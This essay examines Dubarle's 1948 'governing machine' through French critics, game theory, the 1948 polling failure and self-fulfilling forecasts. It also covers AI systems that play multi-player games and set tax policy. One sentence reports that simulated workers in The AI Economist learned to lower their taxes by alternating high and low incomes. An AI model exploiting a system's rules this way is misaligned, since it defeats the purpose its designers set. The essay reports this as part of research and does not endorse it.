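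Kalfon's governing machines differ greatly from Dubarle's. He kept the phrase and the state that collects data on everyone, but he did not mention Dubarle, and his argument does not depend on forecasts, games or leading players. The most important difference is that Dubarle's machine works with the average psychology of a population and does not need anyone's name, whereas Kalfon's files are dangerous because they name individuals. Even his remark about deduction, the closest he comes to forecasting, concerns one person's face.

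He was closer to Wiener on responsibility. He wrote that governing machines are not "d'elles-mêmes" (of themselves) machines for influencing people, since human beings think of the questions and ask them. In his view, the machines make their owners more effective but not wiser. He thought the gravest danger was the myth that the machine is intelligent and infallible, because it lets officials hide behind the machine. He also allowed that computerisation "resserre le filet" (tightens the net), partly by making it harder to cheat, and wondered whether the loopholes people were losing had been freedoms or merely conveniences. He saw freedom as a game with constraints in which a person always has several solutions to choose from. Dubarle's cornered player has two choices, one of which is ruin, which suggests that a state could leave people very little freedom while still letting everybody play.

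Tiqqun used Dubarle more directly. In the English text of *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* in The Anarchist Library, his sentence about the politicians appears above an epigraph from a cybernetician of the 1970s, who asks whether collective life might one day be "entirely rationalized". The pairing makes Dubarle look like an enthusiast too. Tiqqun leaves out his doubt that such a machine could work and his prediction of hell for clear-sighted people. The collective does not mention him again in the pages where it defines its hypothesis and tells the story of Wiener's predictor.

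Those pages contain material that would have gone well with the part Tiqqun left out. The collective quotes the cybernetician Abraham Moles, whom Vaneigem also called a guard dog. Moles imagined "one global society, one State" that managers could protect from every accident of the future. His vision resembles Dubarle's world city, including its ideal of stability, but he does not share Dubarle's horror at it. Tiqqun also summarises the political scientist Karl Deutsch, whose *The Nerves of Government* (1963, though the essay says 1953) treats governing as the coordination of flows of information and decisions. According to Tiqqun, Deutsch wanted instruments that would capture all the information coming from the subjects, ways of correlating it, and closeness to every living community.

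The essay argues that cybernetics has replaced liberalism as the story by which power justifies itself. Liberalism held that private interests would produce the common good, while cybernetics treats all behaviour as something that can be "integrally programmed and re-programmable". Cybernetics makes its story true by reshaping institutions and people to fit it. This would answer Dubarle's doubt about forecasts, since a state that can remake its subjects need not fear their reactions. But Dubarle had offered the paralysis of public awareness as one of two narrow conditions, whereas the essay presents something similar as the general state of the world, already far advanced.

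Academic citations have been more limited. Moatti cites only the remark on probabilistic thinking, and Pontoizeau cites only the quarrel with Wiener. Pontoizeau uses it to argue that people's attitudes to technology express what they want human beings to be, so no proof can decide between them, and that politics should perhaps guarantee this plurality instead of ending it. A state that guaranteed several ways of living with machines would already have ruled out a single supreme coordinator, so the proposal is less neutral between Dubarle and Wiener than it sounds. The think tank Futuribles has republished text from the article as a "future of yesteryear", an old forecast to look back on.

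The group Pièces et main d'œuvre argued that Dubarle's article was still relevant. In October 2021, when people in France had to show a digital health pass to enter many public places, it reprinted the 1948 article together with the 1980 one and added a short preface. People now scanned a device at the door, the group wrote, and obeyed a light, green for entry and red for refusal. It added that "la machine nous gouverne" ("the machine governs us") and that the technocracy hides behind its screens. The group saw a continuous development from 1948 through 1980 to 2021, and concluded that readers must either accept technological enslavement or break with that development.

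The argument has some force, because each stage did make the next one easier. A state without automated files could not have issued the pass, and once the scanners were at the doors, it could change the rule for entry without changing the equipment. But the pass was much simpler than Dubarle's machine. It checked one fact about one person against a rule that ministers and parliament had made. It didn't make forecasts or decide policy, and everyone at the door knew what it required of them. The group supposes that the readers of 1948 smiled or rolled their eyes at Dubarle, but cites none of them.

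The group reprinted the whole article, so readers could check the preface against it. The preface takes one quotation out of context. After introducing the governing machines, it quotes Dubarle as writing that "nous ne sommes que tout à fait au début" (we are only at the very beginning) of what is possible in this line. Dubarle wrote this about the calculators, in his second paragraph, long before he mentions the governing machine.

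## Can government be played as a game?

Dubarle's case for the governing machine depends on treating politics as a game like chess, though the French writers who took up his warning after 1950 mostly left out this comparison. Von Neumann's mathematics supports the comparison well for two players with directly opposed interests, but much less well for three or more, and every government has to deal with more than two.

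### Two players with opposed interests

Game theory comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to describe exactly how an individual tries to get the most utility, or a businessman the most profit, when the result also depends on what other people do. A strategy is a complete plan, fixed in advance, for what a player will do in every situation he could meet. In chess, White has twenty possible first moves and Black has twenty replies to each, so a diagram of the game contains 421 positions, including the starting one, after each side has moved once. Nobody could write out a complete plan for White. But Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, points out that once both players have chosen their plans, playing the game is a mechanical task that agents could carry out without them. A state with a plan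 for everything its opponents might do would have a governing machine in the strict sense.

Forgó explains the main result with a penalty kick. The kicker can aim right, middle or left, and the keeper has to decide where to go before he sees where the ball is going. The table gives the number of goals the kicker can expect from ten kicks.

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
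|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kicker aims for the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kicker aims left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

If the kicker always aims at the same spot, the keeper will notice and hold him to five goals in ten or fewer. The kicker does better by choosing at random, with a 5 in 12 chance of aiming right, 5 in 12 of aiming left and 2 in 12 of aiming for the middle. He can then expect (5×5 + 2×8 + 5×9)/12, or about 7.2 goals in ten, against a keeper who always goes right, and the same against one who always stays put or always goes left. The keeper can use the same proportions to hold the kicker to this average or less.

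Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a figure, which he called its value. Let *x* be one player's random mixture of strategies, *y* the other's, and *E* the average result. If one player gains exactly what the other loses, and each has a finite number of strategies, then

max over *x* (min over *y* of *E*) = min over *y* (max over *x* of *E*)

Under the minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee himself equals the least to which his opponent can hold him. The mathematician Émile Borel had tried to prove the theorem, failed, and come to doubt that it was true.

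The theorem is more useful to a governing machine than Dubarle noticed. A player who has found his best mixture does not need to forecast his opponent. He can even announce the proportions he will use, as long as he keeps each particular choice secret, because the guarantee holds against any reply. The instability of forecasts, which Dubarle thought might defeat the machine, would not matter in such a game. But in few political questions are the two sides completely opposed, as they are in a penalty kick. Even the government and the bakers are partly partners, since both lose if a badly chosen price leaves the shops empty, so the theorem does not cover their case.

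### Three players and a majority

With three players, two can join forces against the third, so the theory assigns a value to each possible coalition. The value of a coalition *S*, *v*(*S*), is the total that its members can guarantee themselves even if everybody else unites against them. This turns a game with many players into a set of contests between two sides, to which the minimax theorem applies. The theory assumes that members can make binding agreements, as two parties in a parliament do when they sign a pact on how to vote, and that they can divide their gains in something like money.

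The simplest case is the majority game. Suppose three parties of equal size, A, B and C, have 100 million francs to distribute, and any two of them can pass a budget. Then

*v*(A) = *v*(B) = *v*(C) = 0

*v*(AB) = *v*(AC) = *v*(BC) = 100

*v*(ABC) = 100

A and B might agree to take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B a split of 75 for B and 25 for C, which both of them prefer. Now A has nothing, so A offers C an equal split. C accepts because 50 is more than 25, and B, who broke the first agreement to get 75, ends up with nothing.

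No division of the money would stop this. For every pair to be content, each pair would have to receive at least 100, for a total of 300. That total counts each party twice, because each belongs to two pairs, so the three parties would need 150 between them, and there is only 100.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern responded by looking for a stable set of divisions instead of a single best one. One division dominates another if every member of some coalition prefers it and the coalition has the power to obtain its members' shares. The divisions in a stable set don't dominate one another, but at least one of them dominates each division outside the set. In the majority game the three equal splits, (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), form a stable set. Moving from one of them to another benefits only one party, which can't make the change alone. But a proposal of (60, 30, 10) would lose to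 (0, 50, 50), which B and C both prefer and can vote through.

But the same game has infinitely many other stable sets. In one of them, C always receives 10, and A and B may divide the remaining 90 in any way they like. Within this set, C has no reason to join either of them. If somebody proposed giving C more than 10, A and B would have less than 90 to share and could both gain by going back to a division in the set. If somebody proposed giving C only 4, either A or B would get 48 or less, and could join with C, restore C's 10 and take up to 90. The set is therefore stable, although C plays no part in the bargaining and receives a share fixed by custom. The argument works for any fixed share below 50, including zero.

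Every division of the 100 million belongs to at least one stable set, so the theory by itself rules out none of them. According to Forgó, this did not trouble von Neumann and Morgenstern. They regarded each stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society might accept, and left the choice of a division within the set to bargaining skill, outside forces or chance. Whether a society tolerates shutting C out then depends on its morals and customs, which nobody can calculate from the rules of the game. Dubarle closed his article by asking for a few serious anthropologists, and this dependence on custom is a better reason for the request than any he gave.

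A state that wanted to play this game well would get little practical help from the solution. The logician J. C. C. McKinsey made this complaint in 1952, when he reported doubts about whether knowing a solution would let anyone play a game more profitably than someone who had never heard of the theory. A perfect calculating machine running party A would be guaranteed only *v*(A), which is zero, because B and C can always agree without it. Cleverness would be some use in persuading B or C to join, but A's position would still be weak. If A held an absolute majority, it would be worth 100 however badly its leaders calculated.

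### From chess to politics

Dubarle took from this theory the word "game" and the idea that a good enough calculator can find the best move. He added incomplete rules and many leading players and treated them as complications of the same basic situation, but the number of players changes the situation itself. Coalitions are the main subject of the theory as soon as there are three players, yet the word "coalition" does not occur in the text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted. Dubarle's state corners "tout joueur" (any player), and he never asked what the players might do together.

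Dubarle should have taken warning from the last chapter of *Cybernetics*, the book he was reviewing. Wiener wrote there that games with three or more players tend to be extremely unstable, and that coalitions usually end in "a welter of betrayal, turncoatism, and deception". Wiener thought this accurately described business, politics and war.

Chess has none of these difficulties. It has two players, and one wins what the other loses. Both see the whole board, so neither has to choose at random as the penalty taker does. The rules do not change, so a programmer can write them all down, and the program can practise by playing against itself many times. A government can practise capping the price of bread only in its own country, and it cannot return the country to its earlier state before trying again. A good chess machine is evidence that a calculator can search a very large set of possibilities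 once somebody has described them completely, but it is not evidence that anybody can describe politics in this way.

The incomplete rules are a larger gap than Dubarle supposed. In the standard description of a game, as Forgó explains, every player knows all the possible moves and payoffs, and knows that the others know them too. The game Dubarle describes therefore falls outside the theory he relied on. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi extended the theory to players who are unsure which game they are in. He treated their uncertainty as if chance had first picked one game from a list, with a probability for each. A ministry that does not know whether the bakers are hiding flour could use this method with two possible games, one with hidden stocks and one without. But the ministry must be able to list the possible games, so the method cannot account for a kind of black market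 that nobody there has thought of.

### Ruin or cooperation: an illustration

Dubarle's boldest claim was that the state could force every other player to choose between ruin and cooperation without violence from outside the game. A small example with made-up numbers shows that this is possible, though for a different reason than the one he emphasised.

Three men, A, B and C, each own a firm, and the state wants all three firms to join its plan. If all three refuse, each earns 10. If only two refuse, those two earn 3 each. An owner who refuses alone earns nothing, perhaps because the firms share a warehouse that he cannot afford to run by himself. The state offers A 11 for joining, and offers B and C 4 each.

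A accepts, because he cannot earn more than 10 by refusing, whatever the other two do. B can see that with A inside the plan, he will earn at most 3 by refusing, and nothing if C joins, so he takes the 4. C reasons the same way. Each owner has chosen the better of his options without being threatened. Yet together they now receive 19, down from 30 before the offer.

The state could achieve this without being a shrewd player, because it only had to know three numbers and make three offers. It didn't need secrecy either, since the plan works better if B and C understand exactly why A will accept. If the state had offered 4 to each of them, all three could sensibly have refused and gone on earning 10, as long as each trusted the others to do the same. Offering A 11 destroys that trust, at the cost of overpaying one man. Economists have studied the same manoeuvre in private business. "Naked Exclusion",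 a 1991 article by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, describes how a monopolist can sign exclusive contracts with some of his customers, so that a new competitor would have too few left to make a living.

If the owners can make a contract with one another, they can agree to refuse the plan and divide their 30 so that A receives 12 and the others 9 each. A then gets more than the state's 11, and B and C get more than 4. If the contract holds, the state must offer the three more than 30 in all, where before it needed only 19. The state calculates as well as before, but it has lost its advantage because it is no longer the only one who can coordinate the others. Dubarle called the state the "unique coordinateur suprême" as well as the shrewdest player, and in this example its advantage came entirely from its role as coordinator.

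Von Neumann and Morgenstern had analysed a market in which the same thing happens to a seller. Suppose he will not sell his house for less than 2, and two buyers would pay up to 5 and 8 for it. If the buyers compete, the one willing to pay 8 gets the house at a price between 5 and 8. But the buyers can also agree that the weaker one will stand aside in return for a share of what the other saves, and then the price may fall towards 2. The stable sets of this game include such bargains, which an economist who looked only at competition between the buyers would miss.

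Whether the state can do without violence therefore depends on what prevents the other players from making agreements. Often the law prevents them. In France the Le Chapelier law of 1791 banned combinations of workers, and "coalition" remained a criminal offence until 1864. An employer in those years could deal with his workers one at a time without using violence, but the police enforced the ban on combining. Sometimes the players are simply too numerous to agree. A million shoppers cannot meet and sign an agreement as three owners can, so the state could defeat them one at a time without passing any law. This suggests that unorganised people are the most exposed to a governing machine, however well they understand what is going on.

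### Games without a solution, and solutions nobody can find

Dubarle assumed that a most favourable decision exists, at least within certain limits, and that a machine only has to find it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that every essential three-player game, in which the players can gain by joining forces, has at least one stable set, but they could not prove this for all games. In *A game with no solution*, Lucas (1968) constructed a ten-player game that has no stable set. He gave the details in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, published by the RAND Corporation the same year.

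Forgó reports that Russian mathematicians proved in 1979 that all games with four players have stable sets. When he wrote in 2004, nobody knew whether this was true for five to nine players. Mathematicians also suspect that games like Lucas's are rare, since slight changes to the known examples give them a stable set. Lucas's result is therefore not much of an obstacle to a governing machine, which would be unlikely to run into such a game. The more common difficulty is having too many solutions, as in the majority game.

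John Nash (1951) avoided stable sets by studying games without coalitions, in which players act independently. He looked for a combination of strategies, now called a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only his own strategy. Every finite game has at least one if the players may randomize their choices. In the three-firm example, the only equilibrium is for all three owners to accept the state's offer.

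Even without coalitions, a three-player game may have no well-defined value, so that even a perfect player could not say what his position was worth. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley studied a form of poker with two kinds of hand, one size of bet, and no drawing or raising. The game has a value if the ante, the stake each player puts in at the start, is no larger than the bet or more than four times the bet. Between those limits, they found at least two cases in which it has none.

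Finding an equilibrium can also be very hard. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that the problem is as hard as any in PPAD, a large class of problems that always have a solution but that nobody knows a quick general way to solve. Most specialists believe no such way exists, though nobody has proved it. The penalty kick is an exception because the two players are directly opposed, and linear programming, a standard method, solves games of that kind quickly.

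A defender of Dubarle could reply that a government does not need an equilibrium. It announces a policy and the others respond, so it needs only to find the policy that draws the best response. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a computer can do this efficiently when there is a single follower, even if the best policy involves choosing at random. With two or more followers who commit in turn, the general problem is NP-hard, and again nobody has a quick method.

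These results are about the hardest possible games, and a particular economy may well be easier to solve. They still cast doubt on one part of Dubarle's picture, because if the best computers cannot find an equilibrium, shoppers and shopkeepers have probably not settled into one. A governing machine therefore cannot assume that people already behave as the theory prescribes, and would have to forecast what they will actually do.

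### What programs can play now

Programs have nevertheless learned to play some games with many players very well. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, plays poker at a table of six. Over twelve days and 10,000 hands against professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Poker forbids coalitions, while players of Diplomacy, a board game for seven, rely on alliances that no rule enforces. Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta announced in 2022, negotiated in typed English with 82 people over 40 online games. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents. However, when Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied some two dozen further games in 2024, they found that Cicero won through its moves and was poor at persuading people.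 In 2025 Kaixuan Xu and colleagues reported that their program DipLLM had outplayed Cicero after training on 1.5 per cent as much data, but in the version of the game without messages.

The most relevant recent attempt at policy is *LLM Economist* (2025), in which Seth Karten and colleagues had a language model set income tax for up to 100 simulated workers. The workers were also language models, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census figures, and they decided how much to work. The planning model started from the federal tax brackets and revised its rates based on the results. It achieved higher total welfare than the economist Emmanuel Saez's tax formula, and letting the workers vote at intervals raised welfare further. An earlier program, described in Stephan Zheng and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2020), beat the same formula by 16 per cent on a measure that combined equality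 with productivity, although some of its simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating high and low incomes. In both studies the researchers chose the measure of success, and the workers, unlike the three owners, could not sign a contract to refuse the tax together.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could test the part of Dubarle's claim that concerns skill. A program would play the state, and volunteers would play firms and households for real money. In other sessions, experienced officials would play the state with the same information. The volunteers could make binding contracts with one another in some sessions but not in others. In some sessions, the organisers would also add a new kind of move halfway through without warning the program. If the program outperformed the officials only where contracts were impossible, its success would come from the volunteers'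 inability to organise. If it still did better when they could organise and when the rules changed, Dubarle would have been right to call the state the best player.

The bargaining has a precedent from the early 1950s, when Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and Evar Nering told small groups of volunteers what each coalition would earn and let them negotiate. The experimenters noticed that talkative players tended to get into more coalitions, though the values *v*(*S*) do not account for talkativeness.

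Laboratory games are still designed games, so the program would also have to work outside the laboratory. A government could randomly divide similar towns into two groups, and let a program choose the bus fares or parking charges in one group and officials choose them in the other. Everyone concerned would have to agree beforehand how to measure success, and residents would have to be free to organise against the program's decisions. A few years of this would give good evidence about bus fares, but much less about decisions that a country takes only once, such as whether to go to war, because nobody can assign those at random or repeat them to compare the program with officials.

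## Do forecasts of society survive people's reactions?

Dubarle's only evidence that people's reactions upset forecasts was the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American presidential election. On 2 November President Harry Truman, a Democrat, beat the Republican Thomas Dewey, although the three best-known polls had all put Dewey ahead.

### What went wrong in 1948

Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* gives the forecasts and the result in rounded percentages.

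| | Truman | Dewey | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Gallup | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| Roper | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Result | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Gallup had Dewey six points ahead, but he lost by about five. All three organisations used quota sampling. The office told each interviewer how many people of each sex and age group to question, and the interviewer chose the individuals. In a probability sample, the people are chosen at random and the interviewer has to find them. A quota sample could match the population in age and sex and still contain too many people who were easy to approach.

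The Social Science Research Council, which promoted social research in the United States, appointed a committee of inquiry within ten days of the election. The press reported its findings on 27 December, the day before Dubarle's article, so he can hardly have taken them into account. Frederick Mosteller and four colleagues published the full report in 1949 as *The Pre-Election Polls of 1948*. They traced the failure mainly to faulty samples, which included too few people with little schooling, and to pollsters misjudging undecided voters and missing changes of mind late in the campaign. Voters' reactions to the published forecasts were not among the main causes.

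The council had a stake in the outcome of the inquiry. Lusinchi, who has studied the inquiry, points out that social scientists were then trying, without success, to get their subjects included in the planned National Science Foundation. They were also arguing over quota and probability samples. The committee kept that argument from becoming the centre of attention, so its report may understate the importance of the sampling.

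AAPOR's *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949) summarises the explanations the pollsters gave at a conference in June 1949. Archibald Crossley thought Dewey had probably still been ahead in late October, and that even a perfect poll could have shown only a close race. But Crossley and Gallup had done most of their interviewing by mid-October, according to Brewminate's *Epic Polling Failures are Extraordinary for a Reason* (2026). Crossley said all their experience came from the Roosevelt years, when few voters changed their minds late, so they had assumed the campaign would end about as it began.

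Elmo Roper compared the 1948 returns with those of 1944, ward by ward. In Boston's poorest wards the Republican share fell from 32.2 to 17.5 per cent, while in the richest it rose from 57.4 to 61.6. More poor people and fewer well-off people voted than before. Statistics from the Roosevelt elections would therefore have misled any pollster in 1948, which supports Wiener's warning about changing conditions.

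Dubarle had blamed something more specific, the players' reactions to the results of play. Some Republicans may have stayed home because newspapers had told them that Dewey was sure to win. Roper's turnout figures would fit this explanation, but they would fit a dull campaign equally well. The statistician Frederick Stephan told the conference that nobody could say how much each cause had contributed, and the chairman doubted that anyone ever would.

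One other survey came closer than Gallup's, without using a theory of how people react to forecasts. According to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, its Survey Research Center had added two last-minute questions about voting to an October survey on foreign policy. Angus Campbell of the Center said that the sample was small and that the answers split evenly, with 20 per cent undecided.

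The election is thus good evidence that voters' habits can change between campaigns, but only weak evidence that forecasts caused the change. Much of Gallup's error came from questioning the wrong people and stopping too soon, and pollsters could correct both mistakes.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the bank

Economists had noticed the general problem twenty years before. Morgenstern illustrated it in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* (economic forecasting) with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train for Dover that stops once on the way, at Canterbury, and his enemy Professor Moriarty sees him go. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and escapes. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury, and a Holmes who foresaw that would have stayed on the train. Neither man can rely on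 a forecast of the other's choice if the other knows about it.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the puzzle by treating it as a game between two opponents. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, nothing if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went to Dover, and a loss of 50 if Holmes reached Dover and sailed for the Continent. On these figures Moriarty should go to Dover 60 per cent of the time, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60 per cent of the time. Moriarty then has a 48 per cent chance of catching him. As in the penalty kick, neither man gains by knowing the other's odds.

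Holmes wants Moriarty's forecast to fail, but a shopper who hears that bread will run short usually just wants bread. "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", an essay the sociologist Robert Merton published a few months before Dubarle's article, describes how such reactions can make a forecast come true. Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and by evening it has failed and the rumour is true. He called the reverse case, in which people's reactions prevent a forecast from coming true, the "suicidal prophecy". If a ministry forecasts a glut of wheat, for example, farmers may plant less and prevent it.

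Merton's bank example also suggests a way to calm reactions that Dubarle did not consider. American bank failures became rare after the federal government began to insure deposits. Insured depositors gain nothing by joining a run, even if they understand how runs work and defer to nobody.

A government may also want some of its forecasts to fail. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg 1986) mentions that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum used a fire-control system as an example of a prediction that alters its own outcome. When the system forecasts a miss and corrects the aim, it makes its own forecast false. This is feedback in Wiener's sense. A ministry does the same when it buys grain because its machine has forecast a shortage. Instability of this kind would not be an objection to a governing machine.

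### Forecasts that come true

In 1954 two papers answered the claim that nobody can publish a correct forecast of society. Herbert Simon's paper was about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about the market for a commodity. Franco Modigliani had spoken at the pollsters' conference in 1949, the morning after the pollsters discussed their failure. He was studying how businessmen's expectations affect their investments, and hoped to add up the businessmen's plans into a forecast that he could check against events.

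An invented election shows how the argument works. Suppose that a candidate would win 52 per cent if nobody published a forecast. When she looks safe, some of her supporters don't bother to vote, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 costs her 1.5 points. When she looks beaten they turn out in greater numbers, so each point below 50 gains her as much. If *F* is the published forecast and *V* her vote, both in per cent, then

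*V* = 52 − 1.5(*F* − 50)

If a pollster announces that the candidate will get 52 per cent, she will get 49. Suppose he could rerun the election repeatedly, announcing each result as his next forecast. The table shows the results, and beside them the results if each point of forecast lead lowered her share by only half a point.

| Round | Forecast and vote, 1.5 points lost | Forecast and vote, 0.5 points lost |
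|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 gives 49 | 52 gives 51 |
| 2 | 49 gives 53.5 | 51 gives 51.5 |
| 3 | 53.5 gives 46.75 | 51.5 gives 51.25 |
| 4 | 46.75 gives 56.9 | 51.25 gives 51.4 |

In the middle column the swings grow wider, and a pollster who always announced the latest result would never be right, though a correct forecast exists. If he announces 50.8, her lead of 0.8 lowers her result by 1.2 points, from 52 to 50.8. This forecast is self-consistent. In the right-hand column the figures settle near 51.3, the self-consistent forecast for the weaker reaction, and the pollster reaches it without knowing the formula.

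The difference lies in *k*, the number of points lost per point of forecast. Each round multiplies the distance between the forecast and the self-consistent figure by *k* and reverses its direction. The distance shrinks if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. If *k* is exactly 1, the pollster's forecast would alternate forever between 52 and 50.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a self-consistent forecast exists under quite general conditions, without requiring a particular formula for people's reactions. If the forecast of a vote share is 0 percent, the actual vote must be equal or higher, and if the forecast is 100 percent, the vote must be equal or lower. If the vote responds without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must therefore be equal at some point. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of bread, flour and wheat,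 the same conclusion follows from a theorem about continuous functions that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved.

If people's reactions can jump, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose that the candidate's supporters notice only whether the newspapers call her the winner, and that she gets 49 per cent if the forecast is above 50 and 52 per cent otherwise. Then no forecast can come true. Holmes and Moriarty are in a similar position because there is no station between Canterbury and Dover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by letting each man choose the probability of getting off at each station, which can vary continuously.

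There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose that voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's vote ends up twice as far above or below 50 per cent as forecast, but never above 60 or below 40. A forecast of exactly 50 would come true, but so would a forecast of 60 or of 40. In either of the last two cases, the pollster would have chosen the winner and the forecast would still have been right. This danger is worse than the one Dubarle described in connection with forecasts, because it can arise even when the forecasts are accurate and public.

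### What the theorem leaves open

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it, because the forecaster must know the whole system, including how far people will believe him. In the election example, if only half of the voters pay attention, each point of forecast lead lowers the candidate's share by 0.75 points instead of 1.5. If the pollster announces 50.8, she will get 51.4, and the correct forecast would have been about 51.1. This error of 0.6 points is small beside the four-point average error that Gallup gave for his polls in 1949. Forecast errors could matter more in a market. Palacio-Vera cites Rothschild's 1964 study of farm prices that swing from season to season, in which the price settled with a perfect public forecast but never reached equilibrium with an imperfect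 one.

The existence of a correct forecast is less certain than the papers of 1954 suggested. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied whole economies in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is a problem for a governing machine, whose advantage was supposed to come from collecting everything.

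Reactions seem to be weak, at least in elections. Gary Orren, a Harvard professor quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Stacking the Deck*, thought that polls have very little effect in general elections because party loyalty outweighs their influence. He thought they have more effect in primaries, where voters choose among candidates of one party. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, links shifts towards the leader to quick, unreflective judgement and shifts towards the loser to a concern for fairness, but reports that researchers disagree about how strong either effect is. If people react in both directions, the effects partly cancel. A loss of 1.5 points for each point of forecast lead is probably far too high for any real election. If the loss were a tenth of a point, the first forecast would be almost right.

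Dubarle could accept all this and keep his main objection. The pollster in the example can find 50.8 because the 1.5 stays the same, but in Dubarle's game the rules change. If, after one surprising result, the candidate's supporters decide never again to trust a comfortable lead and turn out in force whenever the polls favour her, a bigger published lead will gain her votes instead of losing them. A pollster who has finally worked out the old formula will then announce the wrong figure.

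A defender of Simon could reply that this change is itself a reaction, and that a larger formula could include it. This is correct if someone knows how voters learn, because a rule that changes in a known way is no harder to use than a fixed one. Dubarle's argument therefore requires the rules to be unknown as well as changing. If he thought that reactions alone would make prediction fruitless, the theorem proves him wrong. It does not refute the weaker claim that a government will often be using an outdated formula.

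The example also suggests an interpretation of his two conditions for stability, though Dubarle supplied no formula. Unawareness weakens the reaction. If two thirds of the voters never hear the forecast, the loss for each point falls from 1.5 points to 0.5, and a series that would have swung ever wider settles down. Deference removes the reaction. If people leave the matter to their leaders and behave as they would have anyway, *k* is zero, and a forecast of 52 produces 52.

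On this reading, Dubarle was right that both conditions would stabilise a forecast, but wrong that "only" these two can. An alert and independent public will also stabilise one if its reactions are mild, and so will depositors who have insurance. Palacio-Vera even finds a case where contrary behaviour helps. His model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road when they expect a jam. If there are enough hermits, the system settles into a stable state, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even though the forecaster does not know how many people believe him. If nearly everyone is a tracker, people can make a forecast true by believing it. The people in the model can revise their expectations after each error but face only one simple choice,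 so it is much simpler than a real country. Still, it suggests that people who go their own way might disrupt the forecasts of Dubarle's machine less than people who follow the crowd.

### Retraining as people react

Computer scientists have taken up the problem because many programs now forecast behaviour that the forecasts affect. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down an empty road fills that road with traffic. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named such forecasts in *Performative Prediction* and studied what happens when a model's owner repeatedly retrains it on the data people produce in response to the last version, as the pollster does in the table.

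Let θ stand for the settings of the model, *D*(θ) for the data that people produce while it is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on each item of data. Settings θ\* are performatively stable if

θ\* minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from *D*(θ\*)

This means retraining the model on the data its use produced would not change it. A self-consistent forecast is the simplest case.

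Retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable point when ε is smaller than γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the settings change, γ how steeply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. If the loss is half the square of the error, γ and β are both 1, so ε must be less than 1. In the election example, ε is the number of points lost for each point of forecast. The condition fits that example, where the figures settle when ε is 0.5 and diverge when it is 1.5.

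However, a stable point can be a bad outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) refers to an example in which retraining converges, for values of ε between half of γ/β and γ/β, on the settings with the greatest loss of all. The same can happen to a bus company that runs *b* buses and attracts *r* busloads of passengers, where the benefit of the service is *br* − *b*²/2. If the company takes *r* as given, its best choice is to run exactly *r* buses. But people use buses less when there are fewer of them, and in this example *r* is always three quarters of *b*. With eight buses there are six busloads and a benefit of 16. The company cuts the service to six buses, which attract only four and a half busloads, and the benefit falls to 9. As the cuts continue, the company's forecasts of demand get steadily more accurate, but the service shrinks towards zero buses, which is the stable point and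 the worst one available. A better planner would work out how many passengers each possible timetable would attract and compare the benefits. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the settings that come out best in such a comparison performatively optimal, and their loss can never exceed the loss at a stable point.

The bus company case gives a different reason from Dubarle's for distrusting a machine whose forecasts always come true. The rulers Dubarle describes secured stable forecasts by injustice, whereas the bus company wronged nobody on purpose, and its passengers could have read every forecast in the newspaper.

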